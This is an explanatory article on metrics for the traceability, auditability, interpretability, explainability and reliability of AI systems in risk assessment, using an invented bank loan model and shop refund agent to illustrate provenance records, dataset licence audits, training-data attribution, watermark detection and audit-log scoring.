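# Metrics for the auditability, traceability, interpretability, explainability and reliability of AI systems in risk assessment

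## The five properties and what a risk assessment needs from a metric

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act, along with standards and risk frameworks, call for artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be traceable, auditable, interpretable, explainable and reliable. A metric for any of these five properties is a defined procedure that turns observations of a system into a number or a grade. Risk assessors need metrics because they have to judge how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and then defend that judgement to others. Metrics are more developed for some properties of AI systems than for others. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) draws on 63 publications about evaluating AI against the seven principles of an EU expert group. It reports a range of established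 measures for fairness, but mostly starting points for the other six principles.

Two invented systems illustrate the properties. The first is a bank's loan-scoring model, which estimates an applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and payment history. The bank refuses applicants whose estimated probability is above a cut-off. The second is an online shop's refund agent. An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, such as databases, email or payments, as well as produce text. The refund agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and the shop's refund policy, and can issue refunds without asking an employee.

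### What the five words mean

Traceability is how far someone can follow an output back to the data, model version and sources that produced it. Some definitions are narrower. ForHumanity's *Traceability*, a glossary entry from an organisation that writes audit criteria for AI, covers only where data came from and who held, viewed or changed it. That would leave a gap for the loan model, since two versions of the model can score the same applicant differently from the same record.

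Auditability is how far an outsider can reach a well-founded verdict on a system's conduct from the available evidence. Traceability supplies only part of that evidence. If the shop has a perfect log of its agent's refunds but has never written down its refund policy, an investigator could reconstruct every payment and still be unable to tell which ones were wrong. Some authors nevertheless merge the two properties. eGovERA, a European reference model for digital government, takes its definition from general IT practice and equates auditability with "a complete and accurate record of all activities and transactions". The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* keeps them separate. It defines auditability as the ability of a system to undergo assessment of its algorithms, data and design processes, and treats traceability and logging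 as means that help to enable it.

Transparency is a separate property. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, describes it as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. If a bank opens its files to a supervisor in confidence but publishes nothing, its model is auditable but not transparent to applicants. The EU-U.S. definition of auditability allows for this because it does not require open access to intellectual property.

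*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) goes further, defining auditability as the capacity of a system, including the processes behind its development and use, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. It also describes transparency and explainability as critical contributors to an effective audit, and the opacity of complex models as a serious barrier to one. These positions are compatible because the evidence an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor needs the applications and decisions to check whether the loan model refuses women more often than men with similar finances, but also needs an explanation to check whether it refused a particular woman for a lawful reason.

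Interpretability is how far a person can follow how a model works. Explainability is how far someone can give reasons for a particular output that are understandable and faithful, meaning true to the model. A loan scorecard that adds and subtracts points is interpretable because a credit officer can redo the sum. A large neural network is not interpretable, but a separate program may still produce a reason for one refusal, such as too much debt for the applicant's income. Faithfulness is required because that reason may be wrong about what moved the score. Whether a reason is understandable depends on the audience, so an explanation that satisfies the credit officer can be useless to the applicant.

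This usage is close to that in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, where interpretability concerns how a model arrives at an output and explainability concerns why. NIST reverses the terms, using explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why" and for what the output means to the user. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability as the umbrella term. The trustworthiness chapter of BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British edition of the basic vocabulary standard, has headings for reliability, explainability and transparency, but none for auditability,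 traceability or interpretability. An assessor who receives an "explainability score" therefore has to read the procedure that produced it to know what it measures.

Reliability is how dependably a system does what it should, over repeated use and under changed conditions. The literature again uses a narrower definition. Levene and colleagues limit reliability to normal circumstances, and NIST, following an ISO/IEC specification, limits it to a given period and given conditions. Both treat performance under varied conditions separately, as robustness. A risk assessment needs both reliability in this narrower sense and robustness, because a loan model that works only while the economy is growing can do most of its damage in a recession.

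| Property | Loan-scoring model | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | The bank can link a refusal to the applicant's record, the model version and the training data. | The shop can link a refund to the complaint, the order and the policy text that the agent read. |
| Auditability | A supervisor can establish whether the bank's refusals complied with lending rules. | An outside accountant can establish whether refunds followed the shop's policy. |
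| Interpretability | A credit officer can follow how income, debts and payment history combine into a score. | An engineer can follow how the language model inside the agent gets from a complaint to a payment. |
| Explainability | A refused applicant can learn the actual reasons in words that make sense to them. | A manager can learn what actually led the agent to pay or refuse. |
| Reliability | Predicted default rates match real ones year after year, including in a downturn. | The agent pays the right sum to the right customer, however the customer phrases the request. |

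### Risk assessment and where metrics enter

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) describes risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If the refund agent wrongly pays out €40 once in every 1,000 requests, the expected loss is 0.001 × 40, or 4 cents per request. If it wrongly pays out €4,000 once in every 100,000 requests, the expected loss is again 4 cents. Few shopkeepers would treat these as the same problem, so it makes sense to record probability and severity separately. They usually go in a risk register, which Levene and colleagues describe as a running list of possible adverse events with their likelihood, impact and the measures taken. Severity is harder to put in euros for the loan model, because much of the harm falls on people who would have repaid but did not get the loan.

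An assessment starts with identifying hazards, the ways in which harm could arise. Metrics play a small part in this step, but they can reveal hazards that nobody had listed. For example, if the refund agent changes its decision when testers reword the same complaint, a fraudster can try different wordings until the agent grants a refund.

The next step is to estimate the probability and severity of harm. A failure rate, which is a reliability metric, can be used directly in estimating the probability. Severity depends on the sums involved, the number of people affected and whether anyone can reverse the error. Scores for the other four properties rarely give a probability of harm, but they help assessors judge how far to trust the estimate and how likely someone is to notice and correct an error. NIST warns that opaque systems complicate risk measurement, and adds that a risk that can't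 be measured is not necessarily high or low.

The assessor then compares the estimate with a tolerance, the level of risk the organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. A metric is useful at this step only if the tolerance is in the same unit, for example no more than one wrong refund above €500 per 10,000 requests. NIST does not prescribe tolerances and leaves the threshold for each metric to human judgement.

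If the risk is too high, the organisation treats it. The shop might cap refunds at €100 or send larger ones to an employee. Measuring before and after the treatment helps estimate how much it reduced the risk and how much remains, which is called the residual risk. If employees review refunds, the shop also needs to measure whether the agent's stated reasons are faithful, because without faithful reasons the review becomes a formality.

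Monitoring repeats the measurement while the system is in use, because laboratory results may differ from those in operation, and both the system and its users change. A metric for this step has to be practical to run often and stable enough that a change in its value reflects a real change rather than noise. NIST's *Measure*, the part of its guidance that covers metrics, advises starting with the most significant risks and documenting the characteristics that will not or cannot be measured.

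### From property to number

Any measurement involves a property, a procedure and a number. To measure the refund agent's reliability, the shop could take 1,000 past complaints, have two experienced employees agree on the correct refund for each, run the agent on the same complaints and count the matches. If 962 match, the number is 96.2%. It describes the agent's performance on those complaints, as judged by those employees.

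*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) defines measurement formally for a set of systems and an observable relation between them, such as "at least as interpretable as". A measurement is a function f that gives each system a number so that f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a is at least as interpretable as b. Such a function may not exist. If credit officers find model A easier to follow than model B, and statisticians find the opposite, no single order fits both groups, and the assessor has to report one result per audience.

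What one may do with the numbers depends on the type of scale, and Perrier classifies scales by the changes that leave their meaning intact:

- A yes/no answer, such as whether a refund has a log entry, only sorts cases into classes (a nominal scale). Any pair of labels will do.
- Grades such as low, medium and high form an ordered, or ordinal, scale. Any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as any other.
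- A ratio scale has a true zero, and only the unit is free. Failure rates are of this kind, so 2% is twice as bad as 1%. Interval scales, like temperature in Celsius, fall in between: differences have meaning and ratios do not.

Grades cannot simply be averaged, because they give only an order. Suppose two reviewers grade the interpretability of two loan models. Model A gets one low and one high, and model B gets two mediums. If low, medium and high are coded as 1, 2 and 3, both models average 2. If they are coded as 1, 2 and 5, A averages 3 and B averages 2. If they are coded as 1, 4 and 5, A averages 3 and B averages 4. All three codings respect the order of the grades, so the ranking of the models depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. The share of reviewers who gave at least a medium avoids this problem, because it is the same under every coding. Multiplying a probability grade by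 a severity grade, as many risk matrices do, has the same problem as averaging.

Yes/no answers are easy to count, and the share of refunds with a complete log is a proper ratio. But a checklist that adds up different yes/no items, giving one point for logs and one for a written policy, assumes that the two are worth the same. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the choice and weighting of components define what a composite index represents, and that statistical fit cannot settle that choice.

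### Repeatability and validity

A metric should give the same result when somebody repeats the measurement. Psychologists call this reliability, but "repeatability" is clearer here because an unreliable system can have a repeatable metric. For example, an agent might fail 30% of the time in every test run. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists what to vary when checking repeatability in AI: repeated runs, paraphrased prompts, random seeds, tool configurations and time. If people do the scoring, agreement between raters also needs checking. Perrier notes the complication that AI systems change. If this month's score differs from last month's, either the procedure is noisy or the supplier has updated the model. Telling which requires knowing the model version, so good measurement depends on some traceability.

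A metric has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. Strictly, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains, validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. The paper takes two main threats to validity from the psychologist Samuel Messick. The first is that a test can leave out part of the property. For example, counting a loan model's input variables to measure its interpretability ignores how the variables interact. The second is that the score can depend on something else, as when customers rate the agent's explanations highly because they are fluent, whether or not they are true. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the standard checks, which are whether a metric covers the whole property, correlates with related measures, and does not correlate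 with unrelated ones. An explainability score that mainly tracks the length of the text would fail the last check.

An accurate system may still not measure what its user thinks it measures. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that correctly predicts how long employees stay in a job. An employer might read a low forecast as a lack of diligence, but people also leave because of working conditions or better offers. They argue more generally that when several hidden explanations imply the same observations, those observations cannot show which is correct. For example, if the shop's records show 20 wrong refunds, the refund agent may have made 20 and staff caught them all, or it may have made 200 and staff caught a tenth. Checking a random sample of refunds by hand would distinguish the two cases, but another year of the same records would not. The bank has a related problem,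 because it sees repayment only from the applicants it accepted.

Construct validity can still be achieved. Mukundan and colleagues cite the detection of diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The disease has a clinical definition, its signs are visible in the image, and specialists supplied the reference labels. Few of the five properties have a target this clear.

Predictive validity is whether a metric's value forecasts what happens in use, such as failures or harm. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following the researchers Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, lists it as one component of construct validity. It deserves separate treatment in risk assessment because a metric might capture interpretability very well even if interpretability has little to do with how often loans go wrong. Conversely, a count of customer complaints might forecast problems well without measuring any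 of the five properties.

### Model, system and organisation

The properties also apply to different things. Interpretability is mainly a property of the model, so researchers can study it before deployment with the model, some readers and a set of questions. Explainability depends on the model, the method that produces the reasons and the person who receives them. Reliability is a property of the whole system in use. A language model that handles refunds reliably in a shop with clean order records and a payment cap can handle them badly in a shop that has neither.

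Much of a system's auditability depends on the organisation around it, through its documentation, its rules on who may see what, and the independence of the people it lets in. Existing classifications reflect this. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), the EU's self-assessment questionnaire, puts reliability under technical robustness, traceability and explainability under transparency, and auditability under accountability. Levene and colleagues also derive auditability from accountability, which they class as a social principle. In their summary they list only technical and socio-technical principles as ones that metrics can put into operation, but later they include social ones. One can count missing documents or time how long an auditor waits for access, but these are measurements of the organisation, such as a bank or a shop, rather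 than of its AI system.

The difference determines what an assessor can learn from testing alone. A tester who can send requests to the refund agent and knows the correct answers can estimate its failure rate. Test requests can't show how long the shop keeps its logs or whether it would let an outsider read them, so for that the assessor needs documents, interviews and access to the premises. Traceability depends on both the software, which writes the records, and the organisation, which has to keep them. An assessor can still test it directly by picking a few old refunds and asking the shop to trace each one back.

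## Traceability: following an output back to its data, model and sources

To trace a loan refusal, an investigator follows a chain of records. The refusal leads to the applicant's record, the model version and the cut-off that applied that day. The model version leads to a training run, then to a cleaned dataset, and finally to the bank's original files. For the refund agent, the chain must also include a log of its actions and the documents it retrieved while handling the complaint, such as the refund policy.

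### The chain as a graph

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a general vocabulary for such chains. It has three types of node. Entities are things, such as a dataset, a model file or a refusal letter. Activities are processes that take place over a period of time, such as cleaning data or training a model. Agents bear responsibility for the entities and activities, and they can be people, organisations or software, so the word is broader here than in "AI agent". The links between nodes record which activity used or generated which entity, and who was responsible. The history of one refusal might look like this:

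- A scoring run generated refusal 4471. It used the applicant's record, model version 2 and a cut-off of 8%.
- A training run generated model version 2. It used cleaned dataset C.
- A cleaning script generated dataset C. It used the bank's application forms and a credit bureau's file.

W3C warns that such a path is necessary for one thing to derive from another, but not sufficient. Its example is an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, a training run might load a file of rural applicants and then filter out every row. The graph shows what could have influenced a refusal, but estimating actual influence requires other methods.

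Software can build part of the graph automatically. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes MLflow2PROV, which combines the logs of a common experiment-tracking program with the history of the code and converts them to W3C's format. But most machine learning frameworks record provenance in proprietary formats, so a bank that buys its data and model from different suppliers may have to join the suppliers' records by hand.

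### Measures from the graph

An assessor can turn such a graph into numbers. The three measures in this example are illustrations, not established standards.

Suppose the bank draws 200 of last year's decisions at random. Version 3 of the model made 150 of them and version 2 made the other 50. Each decision needs links to the applicant's record, the model version and the cut-off. Each model version needs a link to its training run, each run to a cleaned dataset, and each dataset to its source files. The bank recorded all of these links except the one from version 2's training run to its cleaned dataset.

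The share of decisions with an unbroken chain is 150/200, or 75%. The bank could instead report the share of links on file. The 200 decisions and two model versions have three links each, which makes 606 links, and 605 of them (99.8%) exist. Both figures are correct, but the share of links doesn't show that a gap near the start of the chain affects every decision that depends on it. Here, one missing link means the bank can't say what data lay behind the score for a quarter of the applicants.

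The share of datasets with a known origin and licence can mislead in a similar way. Say version 3 draws on the bank's application forms, its repayment records, a credit bureau's file, public unemployment figures and a table of average incomes by postcode. An employee downloaded the postcode table years ago without recording its source or licence terms. The other four datasets have a known origin and licence, so the share is 80%. But the model looks up every applicant's postcode in that table, so the share of decisions that rest only on data with a known licence is zero.

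The bank could also time an employee who traces each of the 200 decisions. If the complete chains take 20 minutes on average, that figure leaves out the 50 attempts that never finish. A better metric is the share of decisions that the employee can trace within a deadline, in this case 75% within a working day.

### Audits of dataset records

Published records have much larger gaps than the bank's. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning, which adapts a language model after its initial training. The researchers gathered licence information from three websites that list datasets, then searched for licences that the creators had attached to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. If they found several for one dataset, they classed it by the strictest. The search reduced the share of datasets without a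 known licence from around 70% to 31%.

| Website | Datasets with no licence listed | Restricted datasets listed as open to commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 58 of 432 (13%) |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 122 of 432 (28%) |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 7 of 432 (2%) |

The right-hand column is calculated from the paper's counts and covers the 432 datasets whose creators allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Mahari and colleagues report that the websites' labels are too permissive for 29%, 27% and 16% of all datasets, but those figures also include restricted datasets for which the website listed no licence. They attribute the wrong labels mainly to contributors mistaking the licence on the code for a licence on the data. The audit relies on what creators reported and does not establish whether they had rights to the text they collected. The initiative has since extended its audits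 to speech and video.

A model's users also need to know which datasets went into it. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data. The share is higher among models that people use. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, started from models with at least one "like", added the models these were built on, and could link about 26% of the total to a dataset. Anyone reporting such a figure therefore needs to say which models it covers.

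Jewitt and colleagues then followed permissively licensed items along the chain from datasets through models to applications. Permissive licences allow almost any reuse as long as copies keep the licence text and copyright notice. Only 3.5% of the datasets and 4.2% of the models included the licence text. Even when a dataset was fully documented, only 28% of the models trained on it kept its notice, and only 6% of applications kept the notice of a fully documented model.

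### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable inventory of a system's components, including its datasets, licences, base model and known limitations. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, which also scores how complete each document is:

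score = P × Σ (weight of category × fields present / fields in category)

The weights are 20 points each for required fields, metadata and basic information about the model, 30 for model documentation, and 10 for external references. P is a penalty factor that lowers the total when important fields are missing. Average coverage of the five categories, in that order, was 100%, 40%, 82%, 20% and 68%. That gives 20 + 8 + 16.35 + 5.85 + 6.8 = 57 points, and the penalties lowered the mean to 54.3 out of 100.

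Much of this score has little to do with traceability. Every document earned the full 20 points for required fields, such as a serial number and a format version, which the tool can supply itself. Only 39% of the documents named a dataset. Almost all (99.99%) had a description, but in all except 211 (0.22%) it was placeholder text. Several fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in every document. At least some publishers had probably stated an intended use, so the empty fields may reflect what the tool can extract, in which case the score partly measures the tool's ability to extract information.

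### Which training examples influenced an output

Even a complete record does not show which of a million past loans moved a particular applicant's score. Training-data attribution tries to estimate this. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, define an attribution method as one that gives every training example a number for its importance to a chosen output. They also propose a test, the linear datamodeling score:

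1. Draw random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, all of the same size.
2. For each subset, add up the attribution numbers of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
3. Retrain the model on each subset and record the actual output.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and outputs, which compares their order and ignores their size.

For example, the bank retrains its model on four subsets, and one applicant's estimated probability of default is 31%, 25%, 22% and 15%. The attribution totals for the same subsets are 3.1, 1.8, 2.4 and 0.9. The attribution method swaps the middle two, so the ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the score is 1 − 6 × (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. A perfect ordering scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. The score depends only on order, so a method can score 1 and still be far from predicting how much the output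 would change.

Park and colleagues estimate that the test takes 100 to 500 retrained models. That is feasible for a small loan model, and the bank could even skip attribution and retrain without the loans it suspects. Nobody can routinely retrain a large language model, so attribution methods use approximations. Park and colleagues' own method, TRAK, needs only a handful of trained models because it replaces the network with a simpler mathematical approximation. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, this simplification adds substantial error, but TRAK can still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. A later step compresses the data, and too much compression can destroy that separation.

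Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, got much higher scores by predicting how one specific model would behave. Training involves chance, such as random starting values and the order of the data, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Earlier methods predict the average over such runs. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random choices and calculate how the resulting model would respond to small changes in the weight of each training example. When they removed random 1% portions of the training data, their method scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned, it scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than chance. The drawback is that the method needs a separate calculation for each output, and each one takes about as much computation as training the model (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*,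 2026).

Chance also affects the test itself. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that it pulls the score towards zero. For ordinary correlation, the relation is

observed score = true score / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of retrainings per subset and λ is the variance in output due to chance divided by the variance due to the data. Rank correlation shrinks in a similar way. Vary and colleagues estimate λ at 3.43 for an image task and 0.19 for a language task. With the usual five retrainings per subset, a method whose true score is 0.50 would get 0.39 on the image task and 0.49 on the language task. Comparing those two numbers would suggest a difference in quality that does not exist. Their correction estimates λ from as few as two retrainings per subset, and it reproduces the usual five-run score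 with two to five times fewer retrainings overall.

Other tests check whether a method can find a source that the researchers already know, and their results conflict. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that plain keyword search beats more elaborate attribution methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples and tracing facts, and no method came first on every task. A method's good score on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

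### Copies in the training text

Searching the training text for copies of the output takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a language model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of its training text. The tool finds the longest passages that appear word for word in both, keeps the most distinctive ones and displays the documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. It requires access to the full training text, which many developers do not release.

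Liu and colleagues caution against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. If the refund agent writes "we are sorry for the inconvenience", thousands of training documents may contain the phrase, and removing any one of them would probably not change the answer. A document can also influence an answer without sharing a sentence with it. Matching can fail when someone alters the copied text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 points out of 100 below a competing method at ranking the true source near the top.

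### Whether a text or image came from an AI system

Sometimes the investigator has only the output and wants to know which AI system produced it, if any. The shop, for instance, may suspect that a customer has generated a photo of a broken vase. A watermark, which is a hidden pattern that the AI system adds as it generates the content, can help. In a common design for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the system slightly favours words from one half. A detector with the key counts those words.

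The standard measure of a watermark detector is its detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Fixing the false-alarm rate matters because any detector can catch more watermarked texts by flagging more texts overall. In an ordinary text of 200 words, about 100 will by chance come from the half of the vocabulary that the watermark favours. If the detector flags texts with 117 or more such words, it wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary texts. If 65% of the words in watermarked texts come from the favoured half, or 130 on average, the detector catches about 98% of those texts. If someone then replaces half the words at random, the average drops to 115 and the detection rate to about 41%. These figures are calculated for a simplified watermark, but they show why a detection rate needs to be reported with the length of the text and the amount of editing.

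A false-alarm rate of 1% can still mean many false accusations. If 200 of the shop's 10,000 complaint letters have the watermark, the detector correctly flags 196 of them and wrongly flags 98 other letters, so a third of the flags are wrong. If those 200 customers had each replaced half the words in their letters, the detector would flag 82 correctly and the same 98 wrongly.

Signed metadata can also help trace a file's origin. The AI system or camera attaches a statement of origin and signs it with a cryptographic key. A forger without the key can't produce a valid signature, so false alarms should be rare. But a screenshot doesn't include the statement, and many programs drop it when they resave an image. The relevant measure is the share of files that still have a valid signature after passing through the apps customers use. A photo with no detectable watermark or signature may still be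 AI-generated, because many AI systems add neither.

### Complete records and true records

The share of unbroken chains, the share of datasets with a known licence and the completeness score all count recorded links, whether or not the records are true. A wrong licence label on Hugging Face would raise the bank's licence share as much as a correct one. Very large record systems have the same limitation. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) describes one at Meta that covers billions of items and records which process produced a table, but not whether the process worked correctly.

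Signatures solve part of this problem. Erfan and colleagues list tools that sign a bill of materials during training, or use secure hardware to tie a model to the exact files used to produce it. With these tools, the bank could not name a different dataset after a complaint without detection. The bank can also rerun an old refusal with the recorded inputs and model version. If the score comes out differently, at least one of the records is wrong or incomplete. But if a clerk typed the applicant's income as €14,000 instead of €41,000, the rerun will reproduce the same score and every signature will be valid. Someone has to compare the record with the applicant's payslip to find that error.

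## Auditability: whether the records can support a verdict

Even true and complete records of where an output came from may not settle whether a system broke a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defensible verdict has five parts: the action, its context, a ruling on whether the action complied with a stated policy, the person or component responsible, and a guarantee that the evidence is trustworthy. The paper proposes metrics for each part.

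Suppose the shop requires an employee to approve any refund above €100, and the refund agent pays a customer €180. A full verdict might be that the agent paid €180 for a broken vase, that it paid on its second attempt and after an approval, that this complied with the approval rule, that a named employee authorised it, and that signatures protect the records from later changes. Any one of these five parts can be missing even when the others are present.

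### Scoring the log of one refund

The refund took six steps:

1. The agent looked up the order.
2. It read the refund policy.
3. An employee approved the refund.
4. The agent called the payment service, which timed out.
5. It called the payment service again, and the payment went through.
6. It emailed the customer.

The shop keeps a signed log with one entry for each of the agent's five tool calls, filed under the customer's complaint. Each entry contains the tool's name, the inputs, the result and the time, but the shop leaves out the text of emails for privacy. The employee gave the approval in a separate chat program, and the log has no field for approvals.

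Nian and colleagues define two metrics for each part of the verdict. This table applies their formulas to the refund, using an assumed time for the last formula.

| Part | Metric | Formula or scale | This refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Action coverage | relevant actions with any field on record / relevant actions | 5/5 = 100% |
| Action | Record fidelity | average share of the needed fields on record, over the covered actions | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75)/5 = 95% |
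| Context | Phase coverage | phases identifiable from the record / phases | 4/5 = 80% |
| Context | Gap burden | total size of the unidentifiable phases, in steps or time | 1 step |
| Ruling | Decidable policies | policies that the record can decide / policies | 3/4 = 75% |
| Ruling | Detection delay | time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it | undefined |
| Responsibility | Attribution completeness | relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility / relevant actions | 3/5 = 60% |
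| Responsibility | Chain depth | average number of links recovered | 13/5 = 2.6 |
| Evidence | Integrity strength | level 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Evidence | Verification cost | time needed to verify the whole record | 2 seconds |

A phase is a run of consecutive steps of the same kind. Here the phases are the lookup (steps 1 and 2), the approval, the first payment attempt, the retry and the email. Only the approval is missing from the log. The gap burden is small when measured in steps but could be large when measured in time. If the employee took two hours to answer and the agent needed a minute for everything else, the log is missing almost all of the job's duration. Nian and colleagues therefore require each deployment to measure gap burden in one fixed unit.

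The shop has four rules. A refund must not exceed the price of the order, must go to the card that the customer paid with, must fall within 30 days of delivery, and, if it is above €100, must be approved beforehand. The log is enough to check the first three rules but not the fourth, because it doesn't include approvals. Detection delay is undefined because nobody has detected a violation. If the shop copied approvals into the log every midnight and the agent made an unapproved payment at 10:00, the delay would be 14 hours. Violations that the log can't reveal are left out of the average delay, so a short average is reassuring only if the share of decidable policies is high.

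The chain of responsibility runs from whatever carried out the action back to whoever initiated it. For the two lookups and the email, the chain consists of the tool, the agent and the customer, all of which are recorded. The two payment calls have a fourth link, the approving employee, between the agent and the customer. That employee is missing from the log. Because the metrics count only the unbroken part of the chain, starting from the tool, these two chains have a depth of two even though the customer is recorded. The average depth of 2.6 can be interpreted only alongside the true average of 3.4, because systems with more intermediaries have longer chains.

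Integrity strength has four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1 (append-only): nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- Level 2 (hash-chained): each entry includes a code computed from the one before, so a change to an old entry breaks the chain.
- Level 3 (signed): digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that wrote them.

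### Rules that the log cannot decide

The refund's log covers every call, has 95% of the needed fields and reaches the highest level of integrity, but an investigator still cannot tell from it whether the payment complied with the approval rule. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable, a third possible outcome besides "comply" and "violate".

They also prove that a rule is undecidable if any field it requires is absent from the log entries for every step that could supply it. This follows directly from the definitions, since deciding the rule requires those entries to contain all the required fields between them. In practice, more logging in the same format doesn't help. Ten thousand refunds recorded in this way would leave the approval rule undecidable for every refund above €100, while one extra field could fix the problem for future refunds.

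Likewise, if the bank's loan model may not use credit reports older than 90 days, and the bank's records omit the date of the report, nobody can tell from them whether it complied, however many refusals they contain. The records need a field for the date, but that isn't enough, because somebody may have left it empty or filled it in wrongly. The proposition covers only structural policies, meaning rules that a program can check from recorded fields. A rule such as "do not reveal information that could identify the customer" requires judgement about what a text gives away, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

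Checks that only look for the existence of records can give false assurance. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) combines eight kinds of agent record, such as policy logs and permission tokens, with eight kinds of damage to make 64 synthetic cases. Checks that only looked for a trace or for a data schema wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in 75% of cases, and a check for a ledger did so in 50%. Solozobov's scorer, which looks separately for the actor, the authority, the policy and five other properties, never made this error, but its average accuracy was only 56%. A scorer that rejected all evidence would never give false assurance either, so an assessor needs both the false-assurance rate and the accuracy. Because Solozobov damaged the records deliberately, the percentages are weak evidence of how often real records fall short.

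### Who chooses the thresholds and the lists

Nian and colleagues define an agent's run as auditable if seven metrics pass their thresholds. Action coverage, record fidelity, phase coverage, the share of decidable policies, attribution completeness and integrity strength must each be high enough, and gap burden must be low enough. Detection delay, chain depth and verification cost describe how well an audit would go, but are not part of the definition. Because a run must pass all seven thresholds, strong signatures cannot compensate for missing approvals, and the metrics do not need to be weighted against each other.

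Each deployer chooses its own thresholds, and that choice can change the result. This refund is auditable if the shop requires 75% decidable policies and 60% complete chains and sets the other thresholds equally low, but not if it requires 100% for either of those two measures. Nian and colleagues say suitable values probably depend on the risks, the regulations and the policies in force, but they offer no method for setting them.

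The deployer also specifies which actions are relevant. The shop counted only the agent's calls. If it had counted the employee's approval as a sixth action, coverage would have been 5/6, or 83%. Nian and colleagues include approvals among the actions that matter, but a shop can leave them out and still apply the formula. The deployer can adjust the list of rules just as easily. Adding 16 rules that can easily be decided from the log, such as "every refund must be in euros", would raise the share of decidable policies from 75% to 95%, but the approval rule would still be undecidable.

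The formulas also need a value for empty lists, which Nian and colleagues set at 100%. A shop with no written refund policy would score 100% for decidable policies, even though nobody could judge its refunds. Assessors should therefore ask for the lists along with the scores, and preferably agree on both lists before anyone calculates a score.

### Evidence from existing agents

Nian and colleagues have not scored any deployed agent on the full set of metrics. They support their case with three separate studies, all using tools they built.

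In the first, a program scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, for security weaknesses. It reported 617 and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such basic gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not examine any records, and a project with insecure tools could still keep a good log. The count may also include many false alarms. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, an automatic check dismissed 615 of the 680 findings as likely false.

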